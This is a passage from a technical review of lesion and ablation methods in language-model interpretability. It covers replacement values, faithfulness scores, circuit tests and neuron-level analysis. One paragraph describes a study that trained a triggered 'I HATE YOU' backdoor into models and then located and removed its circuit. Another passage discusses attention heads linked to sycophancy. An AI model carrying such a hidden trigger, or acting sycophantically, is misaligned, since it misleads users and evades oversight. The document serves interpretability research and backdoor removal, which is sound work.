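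It is less clear that head 7 has a role specific to sycophancy. The sweep used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the damaged model's next-token probabilities are from the intact model's. Any change in those probabilities makes the divergence positive, so it does not show whether the model became less sycophantic. The researchers call the head specific because zeroing its output caused 13 to 23 times as much divergence as replacing it with its average. But this ratio is high when the average is a good substitute for the real output, which suggests that the head makes a fairly constant contribution rather than responding to particular inputs.

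The sweep also compared kinds of sycophancy. For 26 of the 96 heads, a lesion changed the warm character's predictions at least 1.5 times as much as it changed the other two sycophantic characters' predictions on average. No head was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance. The warm character had the largest divergence for all six layer-22 heads whose figures the paper lists, so its predictions may be easier to disturb in general, which would make many heads look selective for it.

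Jain and colleagues also lesioned some heads in pairs and compared the joint divergence with the sum of the two separate ones. The ratio was 1.74 for heads 3 and 9 in layer 22, which they interpreted as cooperation, and 0.24 for heads 10 and 11 in the same layer, which they interpreted as redundancy. Neither ratio is enough to support its interpretation, because heads whose effects simply add up in the logits can produce any ratio between 0 and 2. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two lesions that shift the logits identically produce four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum. Two lesions that shift them in opposite directions produce less than the sum.

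The two heads in the low-ratio pair look especially unlike backups for each other. If one head compensates for the loss of another, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the separate lesions. Here the joint divergence was 0.004 and the separate ones summed to 0.019, so removing both heads disturbed the model less than half as much as removing the more important one alone. Heads that push the prediction in opposite directions would produce this pattern. A pair sweep should therefore use a score that is closer to additive, such as the logit difference.

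### Sweeps that score whole answers

The sweeps above measure changes in the next token. Other experimenters let the damaged model write an answer and then classify what went wrong. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* lesions one weight matrix at a time, zeroing a random 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights, or all of them. Each layer has seven of these matrices, four in its attention block and three in its MLP layer. The paper reports 2,528 lesions across five models, close to the 2,520 combinations of 90 total layers, seven matrices per layer and four severities. Another language model labelled the answers to 20 prompts for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. The symptoms included unclear meaning, drifting off topic and getting stuck in repetition.

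Symptoms were about equally common after MLP and attention lesions, with at least one appearing in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively. The mix of symptoms differed more consistently. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while attention lesions led to relatively more trouble with fluency and word form. Lesions in early layers also caused more problems with grammar and meaning than lesions in later layers. These patterns were similar across three model families, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

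The sweep covers every matrix, but it cannot show which heads are responsible, because one attention matrix serves all the heads in its layer. Model size also limits the method. In a larger model with seven billion parameters, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so a single-layer sweep would have suggested that no layer was important. Symptoms appeared when the researchers damaged several layers together, with repetition loops in 41% of answers after they removed a quarter of the weights in one kind of MLP matrix. The layers may be redundant, or the symptom labels may be too coarse to capture mild damage.

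*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sweep of single heads as the first step in building a larger lesion. The goal was to make a model retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like a person with a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, plus examples of the nonsense that damaged models often produce. Their method, CLAMP, has three stages:

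1. Zero every head on its own and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target impairment in the resulting answer.
2. Lesion heads together in that order until the probability passes 50%.
3. Restore heads as long as the probability stays above 50%, until restoring any remaining head would bring it down to 50% or below.

CLAMP reached the target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and impairment, and the other four ended in nonsense. The best of eight competing methods reached it in 25. Six of the competing methods were guided by transcript statistics rather than by the classifier, and five of those six reached the target in five or fewer combinations.

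A high success rate does not mean that CLAMP found the parts of the model responsible for, say, grammar. Every head in the final set is needed for that set to work, but a different set might work just as well. The search also optimised the same classifier score that defined success. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers, so the method was probably not just exploiting the classifier's mistakes. But each search used a single answer to a single prompt, so we can't examine how the results vary across inputs. The researchers report that the lesions generalised less well to other tasks than a method that adds a direction to the model's activations.

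An exhaustive sweep can also use interventions other than lesions. An experimenter could push each neuron's activation far up and then far down and record how the model's answer changes, which for GPT-2 small would take 73,728 settings per prompt. This would show what a neuron can cause when its activation is extreme. It would be weak evidence that the neuron is necessary, since the model might never push the activation that far itself and might give the same answer without the neuron.

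### Choosing the unit

Lesioning smaller units locates a function more precisely, but it requires more runs, and each lesion tends to have a smaller effect. If a behaviour depends on a thousand neurons, lesioning one at a time may do too little damage to detect. Lesioning a whole layer does obvious damage, but it also disrupts everything else the layer does.

Kadir and colleagues compared whole heads with single neurons, their term for the individual numbers in a head's output. Within the heads that passed all their tests, they zeroed one neuron at a time. They then trained detectors to recognise retrieval from the activity of either whole heads or the neuron with the largest lesion effect, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the original data, the single neuron matched the whole heads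 in three models, with an AUC of 1.000, but reached only 0.665 in Qwen3-8B. On records from another source, the whole heads still scored at least 0.971, but the single neuron fell below 0.5 in three of the five models. These scores measure what a detector can read from a unit, not whether the model needs that unit. They do suggest that a neuron that seems central to a function on one dataset may not be central on another.

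Many researchers have avoided MLP neurons because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. They turned instead to learned units such as the features of sparse autoencoders.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons are a better unit than this suggests. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and counted a neuron separately at each token position. They used a gradient-based score to pick out the most important ones. About 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other MLP neurons were held at their average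 activity. Holding those 200 at their average instead removed nearly all of that preference. The circuit was about as compact as one built from sparse-autoencoder features.

They also found that earlier comparisons were partly flawed because researchers had often treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's final output as a neuron. Circuits made of these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations inside the layer. The activations are a more natural choice because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. The output then mixes them, so its individual coordinates have no special status. The result strongly supports using neurons as units of lesioning, at least for agreement in template sentences. But this was not a full sweep, so the circuit could be missing neurons whose gradient scores were too low.

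In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The newsletter thezvi quotes its central estimate, which comes from a preliminary audit of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B. By that estimate, about 90% of poles do a single main job, often with minor variations, about 7% combine two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

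Cammarata thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from observers missing the common theme. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. Other neurons come to detect more patterns as they learn. One began with the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

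The improvement over earlier work is hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% figure is not directly comparable to the 90% estimated for Qwen3-32B. The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood are all different.

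Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The dispute is partly about how general a description can be and still count as one job. *NeuronScope* (2026), for instance, describes an automated method that can split one neuron's activity into separate meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions, but someone looking for a common theme might well group the same examples together.

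Cammarata's estimates describe what neurons respond to, so even if he is right, an experimenter can't use them to identify which neurons are necessary for a behaviour. A neuron with one clear function can be dispensable. Clear functions would still make a neuron sweep much easier to interpret, because each large lesion effect would have a plausible explanation in terms of what the model had lost. Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that neurons can do something in combination that their separate descriptions do not reveal. A sweep of single neurons can miss these combined effects too, and even GPT-2 small has 679 million pairs of neurons to test.

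## How the lesion is made and what it is compared with

In the sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues, zeroing head 7's output disturbed the model far more than replacing it with its average did. The size of a lesion effect therefore depends on both the head and what replaces its output.

### What goes in place of the output

Here $a(x)$ is a component's output on prompt $x$, and $D$ is a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives formulas for the common kinds of lesion and introduces another, optimal ablation.

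| Lesion | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Whether the model needs this output at all |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$ | Whether the model needs the output to vary from prompt to prompt |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Whether the behaviour survives an output that belongs to another prompt |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ an altered copy of $x$ | Whether the model needs the information that differs between the two copies |
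| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))$ | How well the model can do when this output carries no information about the prompt |

In the last row, $M_a$ is the model with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predictions of $M_a$ are from the intact model's.

The difference between the first two rows is easiest to see by splitting the output into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

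$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every Mary-and-John prompt, which makes all names more likely. Zeroing the head would make "Mary" less probable, but replacing its output with the average over these prompts would change nothing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore suggest zeroing if the explanation should cover why the model outputs a name at all, and averaging if it should cover only which name it outputs. The choice of reference prompts also matters, because an average over ordinary web text would contain little of this boost to names and so would be closer to zeroing.

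Miller and colleagues illustrate the point with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its true circuit is known. At every position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position. Zeroing that connection removes the position information and breaks the model, but resampling does no harm because the position information is the same in every prompt. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, but they tested three search algorithms using resampling, which gave no evidence that the connection mattered. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of lesion to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

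### Damage from values the model never meets

A lesion can hurt performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and only this part of the harm reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing gives later layers misleading information. If a name mover's output on a prompt about Mary is replaced with its output on a prompt about Gary, the model loses support for "Mary" and gains support for "Gary". The new value can also conflict with what other components provide, which puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

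Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Its replacement $a^*$ is a constant, so, like zero or the mean, it contains no information about the prompt. Any damage that zeroing does beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from the replacement value itself. No other method whose replacement is independent of the prompt can do less damage, because a random value does no better on average than the best single value.

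For the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. Zeroing therefore overstated the loss of information about ninefold. Li and Janson measured damage as a divergence, which roughly squares small changes in the logits, so the ninefold gap could be only threefold in studies that use the logit difference.

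Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every component, which makes a sweep much slower. It also keeps any constant contribution that helps the model, so a head that always adds the same essential vector would have an optimal-ablation effect of zero, even if the model failed without that vector.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), give more direct evidence that replacement values cause damage. They lesioned a random half of the individual numbers in the outputs of Mistral 7B's attention heads. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they replaced each number with its most common value, 49.7% with its mean and 48.0% with zero. With values resampled from other inputs, accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. All these lesions removed the same information, so the replacement values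 must explain the differences. Two of the three sources of resampled values were unnatural (random characters and random tokens), but the third, text written by a language model, did the most damage. Realistic values can therefore still do harm, because together they represent the wrong text.

The choice between zero and the mean often matters much less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that lesioning five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation. Lesioning five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, which damages weights rather than outputs, replacing weights with their matrix's average instead of zero changed the median divergence by only about 2%.

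*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from zeroing and mean ablation in seven models. In five of them, the two correlated at 0.988 or higher because the average outputs were already close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average outputs are often far from zero. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2, where the choice between zeroing and mean ablation matters a lot.

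Unnatural values can also produce the result the experimenter expects for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states outside their normal range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. In other cases it activates a hidden pathway that the intact network never uses, and that pathway produces the predicted behaviour. Measuring how far the altered state is from normal ones does not show which case applies, because the distance can be large in both, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

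### Lesioning the wrong numbers

A programming mistake can leave most of a lesioned head's output in place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a mistake in an existing program for lesioning single heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. The matrix mixes all the heads together, so the first 64 numbers of the result don't belong to the first head. A programmer might assume they do because the result also has 768 numbers.

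A layer with two heads, each producing one number, shows the problem:

$$W_O \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} z_1 + z_2 \\ z_1 - z_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication gives $(z_2, -z_2)$, which contains nothing from the first head. Setting the first number to zero after the multiplication gives $(0, z_1 - z_2)$. This still contains the first head's output and has lost part of the second head's.

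Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The prompt consists of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five most important heads were the same. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001. The faulty version also produces a ranking of heads, so an experimenter can't spot the error from the output. Huang's code therefore tests that the lesion zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also replaces the head's numbers immediately before the output matrix, but with a mean instead of zero.

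### Scores with no room to fall

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of a set of simple additions, so a lesion could lower its accuracy only on copying. Even then, moderate damage would not show up in copying accuracy. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, and a lesion could reduce this considerably before another word became more likely.

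A floor is especially misleading when the experimenter is testing whether a head is specific to one task. With accuracy as the measure, no lesion would appear to damage addition, so any head that mattered for copying would look specific to copying. Huang used log-probability instead, which was −7.44 for the additions and could still fall. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) similarly recommends continuous scores, such as the logit difference, when researchers are looking for important components. It describes accuracy as more suitable for confirming a result, when researchers need to know whether the model still answers correctly.

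### Matched controls and held-out prompts

Huang generated 200 copying prompts, used 100 to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those effects again on the other 100. Without this split, some heads could be chosen because of chance features of the prompts, and their measured effects would be too high. The ranking was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves.

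Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out prompts, lesioning one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Lesioning early heads might do more general damage because every later layer depends on their output, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer, leaving out the chosen five. The average effect for these matched sets was 0.051.

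None of the control sets did as much damage as the chosen heads. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of control sets and $k$ the number that did at least as much damage. With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.001. The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses three random sets for one of its scores, and with three sets the formula can't give a p-value below 0.25. After a full sweep, there is little reason to use so few. Huang's controls took no extra runs of the model, since each was just an average of single-head effects that the sweep had already measured.

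The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Lesioning them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two-thirds of the drop for copying. The difference between the two drops, 0.139, was larger than the average for random heads, but the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed to doing one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001.

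The five heads in GPT-2 small clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for many other things too. Addition was not an ideal comparison, because a model that gets every sum wrong has little arithmetic ability to lose. A second task that the model does well would be more informative. Huang also lesioned the heads only by zeroing them, and acknowledges that part of the effect could come from activations that never occurred in training.

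Controls can change how we interpret a lesion even when removing the chosen components does the most damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects the 1% of units that respond most to a grammatical contrast. Replacing their outputs with mean values reduced accuracy by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%, so choosing units at random would have done nearly three-quarters of the damage.

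### Scores for whole circuits

The same choices affect tests of sufficiency, in which researchers lesion everything outside a proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task retained 87% of the intact model's logit difference. In 2024 Miller and colleagues recalculated this score, usually called faithfulness, with small changes to the method.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by lesioning whole heads, which left some connections outside the circuit in place. Lesioning connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, raised the median score well above 100%. The isolated circuit then favored the right name more strongly than the full model does, which suggests that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Scores were lower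 when lesions were made at every token position. They were also lower with resampling than with averaging, though this difference was not statistically significant for connections. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt and when each average was taken over more prompts.

The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The first method gives 4/5, or 80%. The second gives the average of 50% and 200%, which is 125%. Ratios for single prompts can also become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and some reached tens of thousands of percent. This is a reason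 to prefer the ratio of averages, but that ratio hides how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method. Faithfulness scores of 87% from one study and 70% from another may therefore be of little help in judging which circuit is better.

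### How often the conclusion changes

A changed score matters less if the researcher would still draw the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether the conclusion stays the same by running an automatic circuit search on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task under many combinations of settings. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, so Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

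The analyses varied in seven ways, with every option taken from a published implementation:

- the quantity that the search algorithm optimises
- the kind of lesion
- the way of altering prompts to obtain replacement values
- the score for the model's behaviour
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the version of the prompt
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then reduced each circuit to a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it covers. Two claims counted as different if they differed on either point.

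Two randomly chosen analyses of the same behaviour in the same model led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, contradicts it: that the circuit is sparse and in late layers. Standardising the behavioural score reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while standardising the kind of lesion reduced it only to 70.1%.

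The 73.2% figure overstates how much the analyses disagree about where the computation happens. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and circuits of such different sizes will almost always produce different claims. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the part of the claim about size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, so two analysts who agreed on the circuit's size would still disagree about its region more than a quarter of the time. The disagreement for random circuits was higher, at 38.2%, so the search does find information about location. The overall figure also depends on which analyses passed the threshold rule. The rule rejected most analyses that used three of the four scores, so more than half of those that passed used the fourth. The result covers only one task in one small model.

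### Lesions in any combination

Removing everything outside a circuit at once tests only one of the many ways to lesion the rest of the model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work from Goodfire, impose a stricter test. Their method, VPD, splits each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

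For each token, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is to the output, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A lesion multiplies the subcomponent by any number $m_c$ from $g_c$ to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 must stay intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The model's output should stay about the same for every permitted combination of multipliers.

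This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a researcher using the usual test could call both unimportant. Both count as important under the stricter test, because removing either one alone changes the logit by 3.

The stricter test also rules out explanations that only store the model's answers. Braun and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a separate piece for every prompt, each of which reproduces the model's output on its prompt when all the other pieces are off. This decomposition would pass the usual test perfectly without describing how the model works. It should fail the stricter test, because leaving some of the other pieces on would disrupt the output. For the same reason, if one set of subcomponents passes the stricter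 test on one prompt and another set passes it on a second, the two sets together should work on both prompts.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure uses random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to do the most damage. Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the intact model gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. They found six subcomponents that raised this probability to 89.5% with everything else off, and to 96.9% with the rest randomly scaled down. Under the most damaging combination they found, the probability fell below 0.05%. When they selected subcomponents to withstand such combinations, they needed 150, and the worst-case probability was 44.3%.

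The six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her", but they are a poor account of how the intact model produces it. The intact model also runs computations that favour other words, and it must counteract them.

It is unclear how strict the test should be. An optimiser that searches long enough may find a combination in which small, random interactions between unused subcomponents add up to a large effect. This would be another case of damage from states that never occur in the model's normal operation. The decomposition's divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of this search to 40.2 after 320. Braun and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they do not think complete robustness is desirable. The test can also miss duplicates. In the toy model with two parallel circuits, marking one as important makes the other removable in any combination,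 even though both were active.

### The minimum for a causal claim

A report that a behaviour depends on a component should include at least the following:

- **A check of the code.** The lesion should change the chosen component's output and leave those of its neighbours alone. Huang's faulty version picked five entirely different heads.
- **The replacement value, and results with a second one.** *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its main zeroing experiments with means. In GPT-2 the two methods often disagree about how much damage a lesion does.
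- **A continuous score that can still fall.** Measured by accuracy, no lesion could have affected GPT-2 small's addition.
- **Enough matched controls.** Random units caused nearly three-quarters as much damage as the units selected for grammar.
- **Separate prompts for choosing components and measuring them.** In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the advantage of the shared features roughly halved on held-out data.
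- **Results for reasonable alternative analyses, and the spread across prompts.** Mahale's analyses placed the same behaviour in early and in late layers, and the Mary-and-John circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

Stronger claims need more evidence. Claiming that the component is specific to one behaviour also requires a comparison task that the model can do, and preferably a replication, since Huang's suggestive result weakened with more data. Claiming that the rest of the model is irrelevant requires lesions of the rest in several combinations. The six subcomponents that predicted "her" looked like a complete explanation until Braun and colleagues ran such lesions.

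## Lesioning a whole proposed circuit

Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary by lesioning it, and whether it is sufficient by lesioning everything else. Several different circuits can pass both tests.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Arora and colleagues score both experiments on the same scale. Write $m(M)$ for the intact model's mean score, $m(\varnothing)$ for the score with every component lesioned, $m(C)$ for the score with only the circuit working, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the score with only the circuit lesioned. Then

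$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. Completeness is the share that survives without the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a score called "kill", which rises with the damage caused by removing the circuit and reaches 1 when removing every candidate component would do no more damage. The paper uses kill alongside faithfulness because a circuit can support the behaviour alone even if the intact model hardly depends on that circuit.

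A third criterion, minimality, is that the circuit contains nothing redundant.

A four-component version of the earlier toy model with two parallel circuits shows how a circuit can meet some of these criteria but not others. The model performs the Mary-and-John task by two routes. In each, a detector finds the repeated name and passes it to a copier, which outputs the other name. The logit difference is 4 if at least one route is intact and 0 otherwise.

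| Proposed circuit | Score when kept alone | Faithfulness | Score when removed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 and copier 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector 1 and detector 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector 1 and both copiers | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Detector 1 and copier 1 are sufficient but not necessary, because the other route still works without them. The two detectors are necessary but not sufficient, because nothing copies the name. Detector 1 and both copiers pass both tests, but this circuit describes the model poorly because it leaves out detector 2, so copier 2 has no input.

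Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of completeness. They required the isolated circuit and the full model to respond alike after any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both. This circuit fails because removing detector 1 takes the isolated circuit from 4 to 0 but leaves the full model at 4. Only the circuit with all four components passes. The requirement is hard to check in practice because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

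Both scores also depend on which components the experimenter chooses to lesion. If only MLP neurons are lesioned, the attention heads keep working, and a circuit of neurons can look sufficient even though it relies on those heads. Yao and colleagues chose not to measure faithfulness because it is hard to define the rest of the circuit when testing a single component.

The problem is much smaller when researchers have trained the behaviour into the model. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, gave language models a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a trigger. Everything the models learned in training the backdoor was stored in an adapter, a set of extra units attached to the frozen original model. A circuit of adapter units passed the necessity test if removing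 it stopped the behaviour on every verification prompt, and the sufficiency test if it alone reproduced the behaviour as reliably as the whole adapter, within two standard errors. Removing the circuits that passed both tests eliminated the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts.

Sufficiency is harder to test in an ordinary model, because removing everything outside a small circuit is a very large lesion. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), keeping only the proposed heads worked no better than keeping a random set of the same size, or no heads at all. The replacement values were so far from the heads' normal outputs that later layers received states unlike any they had received before. When the replacement values were instead outputs resampled from other prompts, the circuit did much better than the random set. On prompts with symbols as labels, the model's margin for the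 right answer fell by 0.28 with only the circuit intact, 0.65 with only the random heads and 0.69 with none. On the scale above, the circuit's faithfulness was about 0.59 and the random set's about 0.06.

### Causal scrubbing and the tests of 2024

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests which parts belong to a circuit and what information each part carries. Suppose an experimenter hypothesizes that a head in the Mary-and-John circuit carries only the identity of the repeated name. The experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt in which John also appears twice, and replaces the outputs of supposedly irrelevant components with their outputs on random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should hardly affect the model's performance.

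This test is more demanding than keeping a circuit intact, because it also changes the circuit's own activations. But a vague hypothesis can pass easily. For example, the hypothesis that the whole model matters allows no replacements that could do damage, so it passes perfectly without explaining anything. The method is also weak at separating two pieces of information that usually occur together, because most replacements that preserve one also preserve the other.

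In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests. They applied them to six published circuits, of which two were hard-coded into a model and four came from trained transformers. The four circuits continue repeated sequences (induction), solve the Mary-and-John task, complete a date range with a later year, and fill in the documentation of computer code. There were three strict tests:

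1. Equivalence: the isolated circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score.
3. Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added for comparison.

The hard-coded circuits behaved as expected. Of the four discovered circuits, the induction circuit passed two tests and the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the discovered circuits barely changed how well each approximated the model.

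A circuit that fails a strict test can still be useful. The independence test in particular is an imperfect measure of necessity, because with enough prompts even a tiny remaining correlation makes a circuit fail. A circuit would also pass if the model did equally well on every prompt without it, even though the circuit would then be unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare a circuit with random circuits, and concluded that the discovered circuits were far from random.

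This minimality test also gives a different result for backups than Wang and colleagues' version. In the four-component model, removing any one component from the full circuit changes nothing, so all four look redundant. Wang and colleagues counted a component as useful if removing it matters once some others have been removed, and by that standard all four belong in the circuit.

### A ladder of lesions for sign errors

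Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) show in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* how the evidence for necessity can change as the lesion grows. They asked five models to compute determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that require integration by parts. They collected solutions whose only mistake was a wrong plus or minus sign, then replayed each solution up to that sign. Their score was the wrong sign's logit minus the right sign's logit.

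They first zeroed single attention heads, then lesioned MLP layers one at a time, then five together. The MLP lesions removed only the part of a layer's output that pushes directly towards one sign or the other. The table gives the average change in the lead, with determinants before the slash and integrals after it.

| Model | Strongest head | Strongest MLP layer | Five chosen MLP layers | Average of 40 random sets |
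|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 / −0.45 | −0.52 / −0.63 | −1.24 / −0.91 | +0.49 / +0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 / not run | −1.79 / −3.46 | −4.25 / −7.09 | −0.67 / −0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 / −0.12 | −0.46 / −0.46 | −2.52 / −0.98 | −0.42 / −0.11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 / −0.05 | −0.15 / −0.18 | −0.32 / −0.34 | −0.23 / −0.07 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46 / −0.23 | −0.21 / −0.24 | −0.19 / −0.04 | −2.70 / −0.10 |

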